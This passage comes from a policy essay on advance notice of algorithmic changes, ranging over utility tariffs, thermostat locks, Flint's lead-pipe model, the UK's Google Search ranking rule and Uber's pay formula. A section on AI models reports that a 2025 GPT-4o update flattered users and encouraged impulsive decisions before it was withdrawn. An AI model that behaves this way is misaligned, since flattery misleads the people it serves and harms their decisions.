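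Panels have their own biases. The agency usually picks the members, who may grow sympathetic to officials they meet every month, and a dozen people cannot represent 50,000. Confidential briefings can also prevent members from warning the people they are supposed to speak for. The home care department could reduce these problems by choosing some members by lot from its caseload, paying them for their time, and giving them an adviser who can read the test results. It should publish the panel's advice when the comment period opens, so that other recipients can disagree with it.

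## Notice of automated changes in electricity, gas and water

Electricity, gas and water companies already have a comment procedure for price changes, while benefit agencies mostly have to invent one for software. Utility customers can rarely switch to another set of pipes or wires, so a company must file any tariff change with its regulator, wait, and let others object. If a formula in the tariff sets the price, changing the formula requires the same procedure.

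### How a tariff changes

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity sales and interstate transmission, while state commissions regulate most household bills. The federal procedure comes from section 205 of the Federal Power Act, which Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014) reproduces:

1. The utility files new schedules with FERC and keeps them open to the public. They must state plainly what will change and when. This applies to prices, to service, and to "any rule, regulation, or contract" relating to them.
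2. The utility waits 60 days. FERC can shorten the wait for good cause, but only through an order that specifies the changes.
3. Customers and competitors can object. FERC can suspend the change for up to five months while it holds a hearing, but it must do so before the change takes effect, according to CustomsMobile's *Suspension of rate schedules* (2025).
4. If FERC has not decided when the suspension ends, the change takes effect. For a price increase, FERC can order the utility to keep records and refund customers later.

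A regulator that does nothing therefore lets the change through. FERC (2020) defended this reading of the Act in a court brief. The dispute was over a 2014 New England power auction. The four sitting commissioners split evenly, so the contested prices took effect.

A utility can also file a pricing formula once and keep using it. The Act, as printed by govinfo (2011), calls this an automatic adjustment clause. Prices rise or fall with the utility's costs, without a hearing for each change. The clause resembles the change plans that the FDA approves for medical devices, because people can object to the method but not to every result.

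California uses a simpler procedure, the advice letter, for changes that don't need a full application and hearings. The state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) sorts these letters into three tiers.

| Tier | Who decides | When the change can take effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff | Immediately, while staff review it |
| 2 | Staff | After approval, or after 30 days if staff have not suspended it |
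| 3 | The commissioners | After they vote |

The CPUC's *General Order 96-B* sets out similar steps for all three. The utility submits an advice letter and sends it to everyone on a service list. Anyone then has 20 days to protest, and the utility can reply. Staff normally finish a first review within 30 days but can suspend the letter to take longer. State law allows up to 330 days, although the CPUC's *Advice Letter Tiers* predicts that most reviews will take much less time.

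In Tier 1, a change can begin before the deadline for objections. Liberty Utilities, a water company, filed *Advice Letter 288-W* (2025) on 19 December to revise a fee from 1 January. Protests were due by 8 January, a week after the requested start. That timing is reasonable for a fee the commission had already authorised, but it would be poor for an update that changed whose water the company shuts off.

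A utility that must notify the regulator of a change may not have to notify customers in advance. The CPUC's *Resolution W-4664* (2007) exempted water companies from advance customer notice for some routine Tier 1 increases, such as those tied to inflation. It recommended a bill insert giving the amount of the increase and the reason for it.

### What the tariff leaves out

Suppose a water company's tariff lets it disconnect anyone who is 60 days behind on their bill and has had two warnings. In one month 3,000 households qualify, but crews can reach only 600. The company's software used to put the households with the largest debts first. After an update, it starts with those predicted to pay soonest once their water stops, so a family that owes $90 may lose its water before a neighbour who owes $900.

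The company has followed its tariff in every case. But as with the home care cut-off, no customer can see the change from their own letter.

Under the D.C. Circuit's test in *City of Cleveland v. FERC* (1985), a utility must include in its federal tariff practices that significantly affect prices or service, that it can realistically specify, and that are not too obvious to need stating. The disconnection ranking seems to meet all three conditions, since the company could describe it in a sentence. But a state commission would have to adopt a similar test for household service.

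It is harder to say whether notice rules should cover software that flags suspicious meter readings. Terms of service commonly let a company inspect a meter and correct a bill without listing what makes a reading suspicious. As with benefit fraud checks, the company can keep its exact warning signs private, but it could still file a description of what happens to a customer after the software flags a reading.

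A company can more easily file the order in which areas lose power during a shortage, because it can draw up the groups in advance. In California, Pacific Gas and Electric prints each customer's outage block on the bill. If new software redrew the blocks or chose among them differently, the company would be changing a published rule and would need to tell customers.

Thermostat programmes usually have written terms covering how far and how often the company can adjust the temperature. But those terms may be in a contract the customer accepted on a phone rather than in a tariff that a regulator has examined.

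Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. The guidance describes good practice in governance, risk management and staff skills but adds no new licence conditions, so it does not by itself require suppliers to announce when they retrain a model.

### Thermostats in Texas and Colorado

In June 2021 the Texas grid operator asked people to use less electricity, and some households found that their thermostat settings had already changed. KSDK's *'Woke up sweating'* describes a mother near Houston who was napping with her daughters, one of them three months old, when the house reached 78°F (26°C). A phone alert came soon after they woke. The thermostat had come with a home security package a few years earlier.

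*Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs* (Mulder, 2021) sets out the terms accepted by customers enrolled in Smart Savers Texas. EnergyHub, the company that runs Smart Savers Texas for utilities, could raise the temperature on their thermostats by up to 4°F, two to ten times a summer, and customers could opt out of any adjustment. In return, they entered a draw for $5,000 towards their energy bills. EnergyHub said everyone accepted the terms in an app and then received emails about their application.

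A television host claimed that power companies had acted without permission, and Mulder rated the claim false. The rating is right about consent, but a person who agreed to a programme in 2019 may still not know that it will heat the nursery on a particular afternoon.

The utility, CenterPoint, could probably have warned people easily. It told KPRC 2 that the event on 16 June, from 2 to 5 p.m., was a test it runs twice a year (*Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely*, 2021). San Antonio's utility alerts customers through their phones, thermostats and local news, and Mulder reports that about 150,000 of its 885,000 customers have enrolled. A company could still object that warnings make more people opt out.

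#### The Colorado lock

On 30 August 2022, about 22,000 Xcel Energy customers in Colorado could not change their own thermostats for hours when a power plant outage in Pueblo coincided with hot weather. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* quotes one man whose setting was stuck at 78 or 79°F. Others reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). Xcel said it was the first time in the programme's six years that customers had been unable to override an adjustment.

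Customers had received $100 for joining and $25 a year. Boston 25 News reported that the terms let them opt out at any time except in rare system emergencies. The lock was therefore probably within the agreement, but the man in the Denver7 report had not known it was possible. After six years in which overrides had worked, most people would have assumed they could not be locked out.

Xcel already had evidence that its notices were not reaching customers. The *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) from its Colorado subsidiary, Public Service Company of Colorado, includes an evaluation of the 2020 season by the consultancy Guidehouse. Most newly enrolled customers who answered a survey expected advance notice by app or email. The company sent no emails, and relatively few participants recalled an advance message in the thermostat's app. Most learned of an event when it began, either from the thermostat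 or because they noticed the heat.

The evaluation also found that 44 per cent of people who knew about an event said they had opted out, compared with 20 per cent of everyone surveyed. These figures don't show that advance notice would double the opt-outs, because anyone who opted out must have known about the event. Complaints about comfort also need careful interpretation, because nearly half of the customers Guidehouse surveyed about a day with no event still reported a change in comfort.

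Public Service Company of Colorado must give 60 or 90 days' notice before it cuts rebates, adds or ends measures, or changes eligibility or technical assumptions, according to its *2023 Demand-Side Management & Beneficial Electrification Plan* (2022). This Colorado procedure works much like notice and comment. The company followed it in April 2022, when it gave public notice that it would improve its communications about events, among other changes.

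On the same day in April, the company proposed looser efficiency requirements for heat pumps. An industry coalition sent written comments, and Public Service Company of Colorado (2022) answered them on 18 May, about five weeks later. So a private utility can publish a proposal, take objections and reply without much delay. But the list of changes that require this process does not include the first use of a lock that the terms already allowed, even though it mattered more to most households than the efficiency rating of a heat pump.

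### Flint: when a city stopped using a model

Flint, Michigan, switched to river water in 2014 to save money, and the badly treated water drew lead out of old pipes. In 2016 the city began digging up the service lines that connect homes to the mains and replacing those made of lead or galvanised steel. Its records did not reliably show where these lines were, so university researchers trained a model on property data, the old records, water tests and the results of earlier digs, and used it to estimate the chance of a hazardous pipe at each address.

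Through 2017, crews found pipes to replace at 6,228 of 8,833 homes, or 70 per cent, according to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019). The city then hired the engineering firm AECOM to run the programme, and AECOM did not use the model's predictions. By mid-December 2018, crews had found lead at 1,567 of the 10,531 properties they explored that year, or 15 per cent.

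Dropping the model was only part of the reason. The earlier team had concentrated on the areas with the most lead, and the city had fewer lead pipes than first estimated. Mayor Karen Weaver also wanted crews to work in every ward and dig at every house on the blocks they chose. But there were still homes left that were likely to have lead. Between January and August 2018, crews found lead at 156 of the 163 homes where they dug in the Fifth Ward, compared with 46 of 1,220 in the Second Ward.

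Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, calculate what a lower success rate costs. They built the model, so they had an interest in the result, but the arithmetic is simple. Contractors received $5,000 for replacing a line and $3,000 for a dig that found nothing to replace. If a share *r* of digs succeed, replacing *N* lines costs:

5,000 × *N* + 3,000 × *N* × (1/*r* − 1)

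Replacing 100 lines costs about $629,000 at a success rate of 70 per cent. The cost rises to $2.2 million at 15 per cent, because crews have to dig about 567 holes that lead to no replacement.

#### What notice could have changed

The city held a public forum on AECOM's arrival in February 2018, where residents heard about a plan to work in ten zones. Even so, Bridge Michigan reported that the reasons for dropping the model "remain unknown". AECOM's project manager told Route Fifty that the firm had only a map of likely areas, but the researchers said they had offered a score for every address and that five emails had gone unanswered.

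A useful notice would have given the expected success rate with and without the model and named the areas that would wait longer. The figures for such a notice existed. Webb and colleagues predicted a 14 per cent chance of finding lead per dig in one precinct, where crews dug 417 times in 2018 and found almost none. The crews never dug in another precinct where the predicted chance was 93 per cent.

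In the city's defence, Weaver said residents asked why crews had done a neighbour's house and not theirs, and the project manager doubted that people would trust a computer model's judgement that their pipes were safe. These were real concerns in a city whose officials had dismissed complaints about the water. Families in the Second Ward might have supported digging everywhere, but those in the Fifth Ward would have had good reason to ask why they were not first.

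After the Natural Resources Defense Council and a group of local pastors went to court, the city agreed in early 2019 to dig first at up to 5,200 addresses that the model ranked highest, according to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*. The success rate then returned nearly to its earlier level. If critics had raised the same objection in January 2018, it might have saved most of a year.

Flint inspected its last line in July 2026. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) reports that crews had excavated about 31,930 addresses and replaced or capped 12,980 lead lines. That is 5,185 more than the 7,795 found by December 2018. One of the modellers estimated at the time that between 4,964 and 6,119 homes still had hazardous lines. The estimate looks accurate if the counts use the same definitions.

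The final total also shows that the city ended up digging almost everywhere. The model mainly determined who waited, which was what mattered to a family drinking the water. A notice rule that covered only new or updated software would have missed the change. An organisation that switches a system off should check whose result or place in the queue will change, just as it should when installing one.

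### Emergencies

Xcel could not have taken comments after the Pueblo outage, since operators may have only minutes to reduce demand before they have to cut off people's power. But a utility can publish a standing rule in advance that sets out what it will do in an emergency and to whom.

Xcel's Colorado subsidiary already gives large businesses a monthly credit for letting it interrupt their power, under a tariff that the state commission approved. Each business chooses a limit of 40, 80 or 160 hours of interruption a year, and the credit depends partly on that choice. The business gets about ten minutes' warning. An interruption lasts at least four hours unless the customer has waived that minimum, and the customer can pay to keep its power only if the interruption is for economic reasons. A new customer can leave during the first year by returning the credits.

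A household programme can be much simpler, but the sign-up page should disclose the thermostat lock next to the $100 offer, with a maximum temperature and a maximum number of hours. The rule should exempt people for whom heat is medically dangerous and specify who can declare an emergency. As of August 2026, a sign-up page for Xcel's programme on GreaterGrid told customers they could opt out "at any time". If an emergency exception still applies, the page should state it in the same sentence.

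Even with standing rules, customers still need a warning when there is time to give one. Under California's rules for shutting off power to prevent wildfires, for example, utilities should warn customers a day or two ahead where possible. A change to the standing rule itself, such as a higher maximum temperature or new software for choosing which homes to lock, can go through ordinary notice because nobody has to make it during the emergency.

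The utility should also publish an account each time it uses the rule, including how many people it affected and how hot their homes became. Public Service Company of Colorado's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022), which went to stakeholders ten weeks after the lock, reported more than 6,300 new thermostat participants that year but did not mention the lock.

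## Notice of algorithm changes on platforms

Utilities have to file their prices with a regulator, but platforms can usually change a ranking or a pay formula whenever they like. A few laws now limit this. The most detailed one applies to Google Search in the United Kingdom and takes effect on 17 December 2026.

### The UK requirement for Google Search

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose rules on companies it designates as having "strategic market status", which requires substantial and entrenched market power. It designated Google in general search in October 2025. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated 17 June 2026, contains a fair ranking requirement, under which Google must rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, explain publicly how it does so, and announce "material changes"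 in advance. The requirement covers results shown to people in the UK, including links inside AI-written answers, but not advertisements. It protects "publishers", a term that includes anyone who puts content on the web, such as a plumber with a website.

An **actionable change** is one that publishers can act on to avoid or reduce its effect on their ranking. Google must announce it at least 30 business days (about six weeks) ahead. A **significant and explainable change** may shift rankings substantially, and Google can explain it, but publishers can't take specific steps in response. Google must announce it at least 15 business days ahead.

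In its final decision, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA sorted some past changes into these classes. Google's policy on "site reputation abuse" penalises websites that host another firm's pages, such as discount-code pages, so that those pages benefit from the host's good ranking. A newspaper can take the pages down, so the policy was probably an actionable change. The CMA also classes changes to the default setting of SafeSearch, which blurs or filters explicit images, as actionable. Its examples of significant and explainable changes include BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2019 to interpret the words of a query in context. Websites could do little to prepare for BERT, but Google could explain what it was changing and why.

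Some important changes may belong to neither class. If Google retrains a model and rankings shift substantially, but publishers can't act on the change and Google can't explain it, the definitions require no notice. Publishers would probably want warning of such a change more than of most others. The definitions also give Google a slight incentive not to investigate why an update has the effects it does.

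This matters for core updates, which are broad revisions of Google's ranking systems. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026), which set out the January draft, counts seven in 2024 and four in 2025. Businesses named core updates as a key concern at a meeting in February 2026, and CMA staff replied that the proposed notes would give businesses 30 business days' warning, according to the CMA's *Search SMS* (2026). The final notes do not include that commitment. The CMA classes a February 2026 core update to Google's Discover feed as significant and explainable because it had a describable aim, to change how the feed shows locally relevant content. But the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* exclude "general ranking improvements", and Google could try to describe other core updates that way.

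#### What Google can leave out

Google made more than 4,500 changes to Search in 2023, so a useful notice rule has to exclude most of them. Under the notes, Google does not have to announce minor everyday improvements, or pre-launch tests that involve only a small share of UK searches. It can also withhold information that would help people manipulate the results or that would significantly harm its legitimate business interests. If it withholds information to protect those interests, it must tell the CMA what it has withheld and why.

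A notice of a policy change should describe the change, its purpose and, where possible, the types of publishers it may affect. For a change to the ranking criteria, Google need only give the intended outcome, not the signals it uses to measure that outcome. The CMA does not require Google to estimate how many sites would lose visitors, although a figure of that kind made the home care department's stronger notice useful.

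Google decides which of its changes are material, but the CMA can check those decisions. The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2026) also requires Google to report the changes it judged not to be material, with brief reasons. The first report is due on 17 January 2027. A similar duty would also suit a benefits agency, because outsiders find it hardest to detect changes that the agency has wrongly classed as minor.

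### Feedback after the launch

US agencies have to answer significant objections before they adopt a rule, whereas Google can decide to launch a change, announce it, wait out the notice period and go ahead without answering anyone. Publishers can write in during those weeks, but the formal route for their feedback mainly operates after the launch. The Gunning principles call for consultation while a proposal is still at a formative stage, and a change that Google has already decided to launch is past that stage.

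The feedback must concern harm to a UK market, and that harm must not be part of the change's stated purpose. For example, sexual wellness shops told the CMA that Google's SafeSearch restricted results from specialist shops but not from general retailers, such as Boots, that sold the same or similar products. That would seem to qualify as an unintended effect on a market. An objection to filtering explicit images at all would not qualify, nor would a complaint that one shop had dropped below another in the results.

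The process then works like this:

1. Google finishes rolling out the change in the UK, which starts a period of 30 business days.
2. If at least 50 different publishers send feedback about the change in that period, Google must pass the details to the CMA within 15 business days. Separate brands count separately, even if one company owns them.
3. The CMA considers whether the change may be causing material harm to a UK market.
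4. If so, the CMA expects to discuss with Google whether the harm is real and what Google could do to reduce it.

If a rollout takes two weeks, the feedback could reach the CMA about eleven weeks after the change began to affect rankings, and the change would stay in force throughout. A small shop could lose sales for most of a Christmas season in that time.

The threshold of 50 also suits large industries better than small ones. If a trade had only twelve specialist dealers and a change ruined them all, they still could not reach 50 by themselves. But the CMA can raise a change with Google on its own initiative, so those dealers should write to the CMA directly.

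DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, objected to the January draft because the process was long and did not let the CMA bind Google to a particular outcome. The final version is shorter but still does not let the CMA bind Google to an outcome. The CMA has said it will not use these discussions to second-guess the aim of a policy. It could fine Google for breaking the requirement, but a change that Google announced properly and applied evenly would not break it just because it harmed a market.

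DMG Media's experience also shows the limits of notice. It reports that the site reputation policy forced the Daily Mail to remove its discount-code articles, which immediately ended a valuable source of revenue. Six weeks' warning would have given the publisher time to renegotiate with the retailers, but it would still have lost the revenue because the policy targeted such pages.

### How the requirement changed during consultation

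The January draft required "sufficient notice" of any material change, which the CMA explained meant at least 30 business days. The News Media Association wanted that period written into the requirement or its notes. Others wanted more time, and the CMA records requests for up to six months. The owner of an online marketplace, in its *Response to the CMA’s consultation on proposed Google search conduct requirements* (2026), asked for one month's notice of simple changes and three months' notice of major ones.

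Google made three main objections in Google's *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) and in later submissions.

Google's PageRank measure treats links from other websites as a sign of quality. Because people know this, some sites buy links to look better than they are. Google argued that revealing more of its signals would invite more of this. The CMA accepted the argument, but it only justifies keeping the signals secret. Google can still announce what it will penalise without revealing how it will catch offenders, as it did when it gave about two months' warning before it was due to start penalising "back button hijacking", in which a page interferes with the browser's back button.

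Google argued that waiting periods would keep improvements from users and could expose them to spam and malware for longer. This argument seems right for urgent fixes. US agencies can skip notice for good cause, but the CMA's text has no express exception for emergencies, so Google would have to argue that an urgent fix falls under one of the exclusions.

The CMA estimated that the whole requirement would cost Google up to £15 million over five years, including up to £1 million a year for publishing changes. Google called the total a serious understatement. A specialised search company told the CMA that dealing with a complex update could take it 500 to 1,000 hours or more and cost a six-figure sum. If that is right, ten such businesses each saving £100,000 a year would offset the £1 million a year for publishing changes.

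Nobody has measured how much of that work advance notice would save, and Google was right that the CMA relied heavily on businesses' own accounts. The CMA acknowledged that it had no direct evidence of unfair ranking, although it had not audited the algorithm. The lack of direct evidence matters more for the non-discrimination rule than for notice, because a warning can save a business work even if the change is fair.

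The final text moved closer to Google's position on most of these points. Google proposed the two classes of change, the 15-day period and a threshold of 50 complaints, and the CMA adopted all three with adjustments. The CMA also dropped its plans for an independent audit at the start and for Google to publish reports on harm to markets. However, it gave publishers fixed minimum periods in the requirement itself and rejected Google's condition that the 50 complaints be about similar issues.

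The CMA halved the notice for significant and explainable changes to three weeks, reasoning that extra time is of limited use to publishers who can't take specific action. But publishers who can't protect their rankings can still postpone hiring or set aside money for advertising, and three weeks is short for these decisions. The CMA encourages Google to give more notice when a change will have a larger impact.

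### Australia's unused notice rule

Australia wrote a similar duty into law in 2021 but has never applied it. In July 2020 its competition regulator published a draft code to help news companies bargain with Google and Facebook over payment. The draft required the platforms to give news companies 28 days' notice of algorithm changes likely to materially affect their traffic. Google campaigned against the code, arguing partly that advance notice would give news companies an unfair advantage over other websites.

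The bill that went to Parliament in December 2020 cut the notice period to 14 days and required notice only for changes with a significant effect on traffic. For matters of urgent public interest, a platform could give notice up to 48 hours after the change. Parliament kept both periods in the law it passed in February 2021.

The Australian code's notice duties apply only to platforms that the government designates, and it has designated none. The threat of designation helped push Google and Facebook to sign payment deals with many news companies, but it did not lead to any notices. The code therefore provides no evidence on whether 14 days' notice is enough or whether advance warning increases manipulation.

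Meta, which owns Facebook, announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals with news publishers. In response, the government planned a charge on large platforms, which they could reduce by paying publishers. It was still working on the reform in 2026. The charge is meant to get publishers paid, so it would not by itself give anyone notice of a ranking change.

Google's complaint about unfair advantage had some merit, because the Australian notices would have gone only to registered news businesses. The UK requirement avoids this by making the notice public.

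### The European Union's rules

#### Changed terms for businesses

A 2019 EU regulation requires marketplaces, app stores and booking sites to give the businesses that sell through them at least 15 days' notice before changing their terms, or longer if the businesses need to make technical or commercial adjustments. A change made without this notice is void, except when the platform must meet a legal obligation or address an imminent danger such as fraud.

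The terms must also set out the main factors that determine ranking and why those factors matter more than others. If a booking site starts to favour hotels that pay a higher commission, it may have to change its terms and wait 15 days. But if commission already counts for 10 per cent of a hotel's score and the site raises this to 15 per cent without changing the order of importance, it can argue that its terms are still accurate. Thousands of hotels may then move up or down the ranking while the published text stays the same, as it could with the home care cut-off.

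The regulation places a weaker duty on search engines because they usually have no contract with the sites they list. They must keep a public description of their main ranking factors up to date, but they don't have to announce changes in advance. The UK requirement is considerably stricter.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a package to simplify digital law, arguing that newer laws cover much of what it does. A business that relies on the 15-day notice period may want to check whether the repeal has been adopted.

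#### Risk assessment before a launch

The Digital Services Act requires online services to tell users about significant changes to their terms. For platforms, those terms must describe the main factors behind their recommendations. However, the Act sets no minimum notice period, so it does not fully replace the 15-day rule.

Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess risks, such as harm to minors or elections, every year and before they launch any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. The public usually sees a version of the assessment much later and has no right to comment before the launch.

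The Commission enforced this duty against TikTok in 2024. The company's TikTok Lite app, launched in France and Spain, rewarded people with points for activities such as watching videos. The Commission opened a case on 22 April, partly because TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction beforehand, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The missing assessment gave the regulator grounds to act quickly. Benefits claimants rarely have a regulator that can act this way when an agency skips an impact assessment.

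#### Changes to how platforms manage work

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, including decisions about pay for individual jobs. Platforms must also inform workers before making changes that affect their working conditions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

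The directive comes closer than the UK's search requirement to giving people a say beforehand. A platform must inform and consult the representatives of its employed workers on decisions likely to introduce such systems or substantially change how it uses them. The representatives can get help from an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the reasonable cost. Self-employed workers, who include many drivers, have the right to information but not the same right to consultation. The directive sets no minimum number of days between the notice and the change.

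### Uber's pay formula

The best evidence on how such a change can affect workers comes from the UK, where the directive does not apply. Uber used to pay its British drivers mainly by time and distance and took a fixed share of the fare, usually 25 per cent. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay for each trip, so Uber's share can vary.

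Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, compared drivers' pay before and after the change. They worked with drivers and union organisers, and 258 drivers used their data protection rights to get their records from Uber, covering 1.5 million trips. After inflation, average hourly earnings before costs fell from more than £22 to just over £19. Uber's typical share rose from 25 to 29 per cent, and on some trips it took more than half. Drivers also waited longer between jobs, and their pay became less predictable.

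Uber's larger share of fares explains only part of the fall of about 14 per cent in drivers' hourly earnings. On a £20 fare, a driver would get £15 when Uber takes 25 per cent and £14.20 when it takes 29 per cent, a fall of about 5 per cent. Longer waits and fares that lagged behind inflation probably account for much of the rest.

The study has no comparison group of drivers who stayed on the old formula, so it cannot rule out the effects of changes in the number of drivers or the demand for rides. Drivers who volunteer for a project with a union may also not be typical. Uber said it did not recognise the figures. Still, the study followed drivers over several years using Uber's own records, and the rise in Uber's share is hard to attribute to the wider economy.

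Uber drivers could see that their offers looked different, but they had no published estimate of the change's effect on hourly pay. Producing one took two years and a university research team. A warning with such an estimate would not have forced Uber to pay more, but it would have let some drivers try other apps or put off leasing a new car.

### Measuring a change with a control group

Twitter used a much stronger design when it replaced its chronological timeline with a ranked one in 2016, keeping a random 1 per cent of users on the old timeline. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked at Twitter, used this control group to compare how far politicians' posts spread in 2020 among users with and without ranking.

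In six of the seven countries studied, ranking helped the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In the UK, it increased the reach of Conservative politicians' posts by 176 per cent and of Labour politicians' posts by 112 per cent, compared with the chronological timeline.

Timelines were assigned at random, so differences between the users are unlikely to explain the result. The ranking still reached the control group indirectly, because its members saw posts from people whose behaviour it had already influenced. The study also could not establish why the gap arose.

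Twitter did not know about this effect when it announced the new timeline, so it could not have included it in the announcement. Some effects can be measured only after a launch, which is a reason to take feedback then, as the CMA does. Google told the CMA that it already monitors its updates partly through "hold-back experiments", which keep some users on an earlier version. When 50 publishers complain, the CMA could ask for the results of those experiments instead of relying on the publishers' accounts of lost visitors.

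### Changes to AI assistants

An update to an AI assistant can change how it treats hundreds of millions of people at once. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had not actively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It released the update even though some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The model had scored well in automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it, but the launch checks included no specific test for flattery.

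An announcement would have helped users work out why the assistant had changed, though it would not have warned them about a fault that OpenAI had not recognised. A longer trial with volunteers might have exposed the fault before the full release. OpenAI promised to announce future updates, even subtle ones, and to let some users test them early.

The next dispute began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users objected because they had built their work around the old model or had become attached to it. OpenAI restored it for paying users within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

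On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, though given ChatGPT's size that could be several hundred thousand people. Two weeks is long enough to test a set of work instructions on another model, but it is short notice for someone who relied on GPT-4o for company.

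OpenAI's promises are voluntary, but EU consumer law imposes some duties. If a change makes a digital service noticeably worse for a consumer, the company generally has to tell them reasonably far in advance, and they can cancel within 30 days. This helps consumers who can identify what they lost, but a gradual change in an assistant's tone or advice is harder to prove, and they may not know there was an update.

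### Is ranking the company's own choice?

Platforms often argue that ranking is a form of editorial judgement, and American courts have partly agreed. In 2003 a federal judge in Oklahoma treated Google's PageRank scores as opinions protected by the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that a platform expresses itself when it curates a feed according to its own content standards. The Court left open whether the same applies to a feed that only responds to what users do.

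Those cases were about what a company may show. A notice rule leaves that decision to the company, but it can still interfere with speech. Few people would want a newspaper to have to tell the government about a new front-page policy six weeks before adopting it. US courts have also blocked some laws that required platforms to report on how they moderate content, so a rule like the CMA's could face a serious challenge in the US.

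The argument is weaker for Google Search in the UK. Impress, a press regulator, and the Independent Media Association, which represents independent publishers, point out that Google describes itself as merely an intermediary. Google also told the CMA that it ranks results solely on relevance and quality. Assessing relevance takes judgement, so this is not a flat contradiction. But people use a search engine to find what is on the web, and they generally don't read its results as an editor's opinions.

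Companies also defend ranking as an ordinary commercial decision. A supermarket can move a brand of soup to the bottom shelf without warning its maker, and a platform with real competitors is reasonably comparable. Google, however, handles more than 90 per cent of UK searches, so a business that loses its place there has nowhere comparable to go. The EU already limits Google's commercial freedom in search. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports a fine of €460 million under the Digital Markets Act.

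The case for a notice duty depends on how easily people can leave a platform and how much they stand to lose. A small forum that ranks posts by its moderators' taste should be free to change its rankings overnight. A dominant search engine can reasonably be asked to wait a few weeks if publishers would use the time, provided it can fix emergencies at once. Uber's pay formula is a commercial rather than an editorial choice, and drivers who have leased a car based on last month's rates have a good claim to know before those rates change.

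## For and against a general duty to give notice

Uber drivers have a good claim to advance notice when their pay formula changes, and so does a woman whose home care depends on a score of 60 when the scoring changes. A general duty would go further, requiring any organisation that uses software to decide cases in bulk to announce changes that alter the results, unless it had a good reason not to.

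The argument for it has five premises:

1. An organisation can change its policy by changing its software.
2. The people a change affects know things that its designers do not.
3. People need time to adapt.
4. Appeals come too late and deal with one person at a time.
5. Anyone with power over other people owes them reasons for how they use it.

Citron gives the fullest defence of the claims about software and appeals. Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019) concentrates on what outsiders know and why they deserve reasons. Neither concludes that every update needs a comment period.

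### Testing the premises

**Software can make policy.** Citron argues that programmers inevitably alter rules when they translate them into code. In 1994, the D.C. Circuit treated a Federal Communications Commission document as a rule, even though the agency had called it a policy statement, because the agency had followed it in about 292 of 300 cases. By the same reasoning, a coding mistake that a benefits system applies to hundreds of thousands of people could be a new rule, even if the agency didn't intend to make one.

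This is persuasive, but an agency cannot announce mistakes it has not noticed. Colorado's benefits system made up to 11,000 errors a month, according to a newspaper report that Citron cites.

**Outsiders know useful things.** Strandburg describes a model that researchers trained to sort pneumonia patients by risk. It did very well in tests. The researchers also built a less accurate version that people could read, which rated patients with asthma as low risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the data made these patients look safe because hospitals had routinely put them in intensive care, where they did well. The medical experts could have foreseen this, but noticed it only when they saw a readable rule. Outside knowledge is therefore most useful when a notice gives people something specific to react to.

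**People need time.** This supports a warning but not, by itself, a right to comment. It supports a delay only when a change takes something away. If the home care department is about to increase everyone's hours, a 60-day wait deprives them of 60 days of extra care.

Appeals are a poor substitute for public notice. American courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone partly by weighing the procedure's cost against its likely benefit. Suppose an expert would charge $20,000 to work out why a benefits system denied a woman $3,000. The fee is nearly seven times the amount at stake in her case, but if the same fault affected 1,900 people, $5.7 million would be at stake. Citron wants courts to count those other cases.

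People need a way to challenge the system as a whole. Advance notice would help, but they can also bring such a challenge after a change. Engstrom and Ho would let a disability claimant who finds a systematic fault in a tool ask a court for a correction as well as benefits. But a challenge after the change can take a long time to succeed. Arkansas had used its care formula for more than two years before a judge barred it statewide.

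Strandburg argues that the law makes officials give reasons because they are inscrutable, which answers the common objection that humans are inscrutable too. Officials aren't expected to report their thinking accurately, but having to justify a decision exposes gaps and makes bias harder to hide. Corcoran (2023) counts "the right to be taken seriously" among the functions of notice and comment, along with accuracy, accountability and democratic legitimacy. If people have that right, a comment period has some value even when it changes nothing.

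An agency could explain a change the day after making it, so the case for explaining it beforehand depends on people needing time to prepare or knowing something that could improve the decision. That case is strong for a change that takes help away from 1,900 people, but weak for most routine updates.

### Delay

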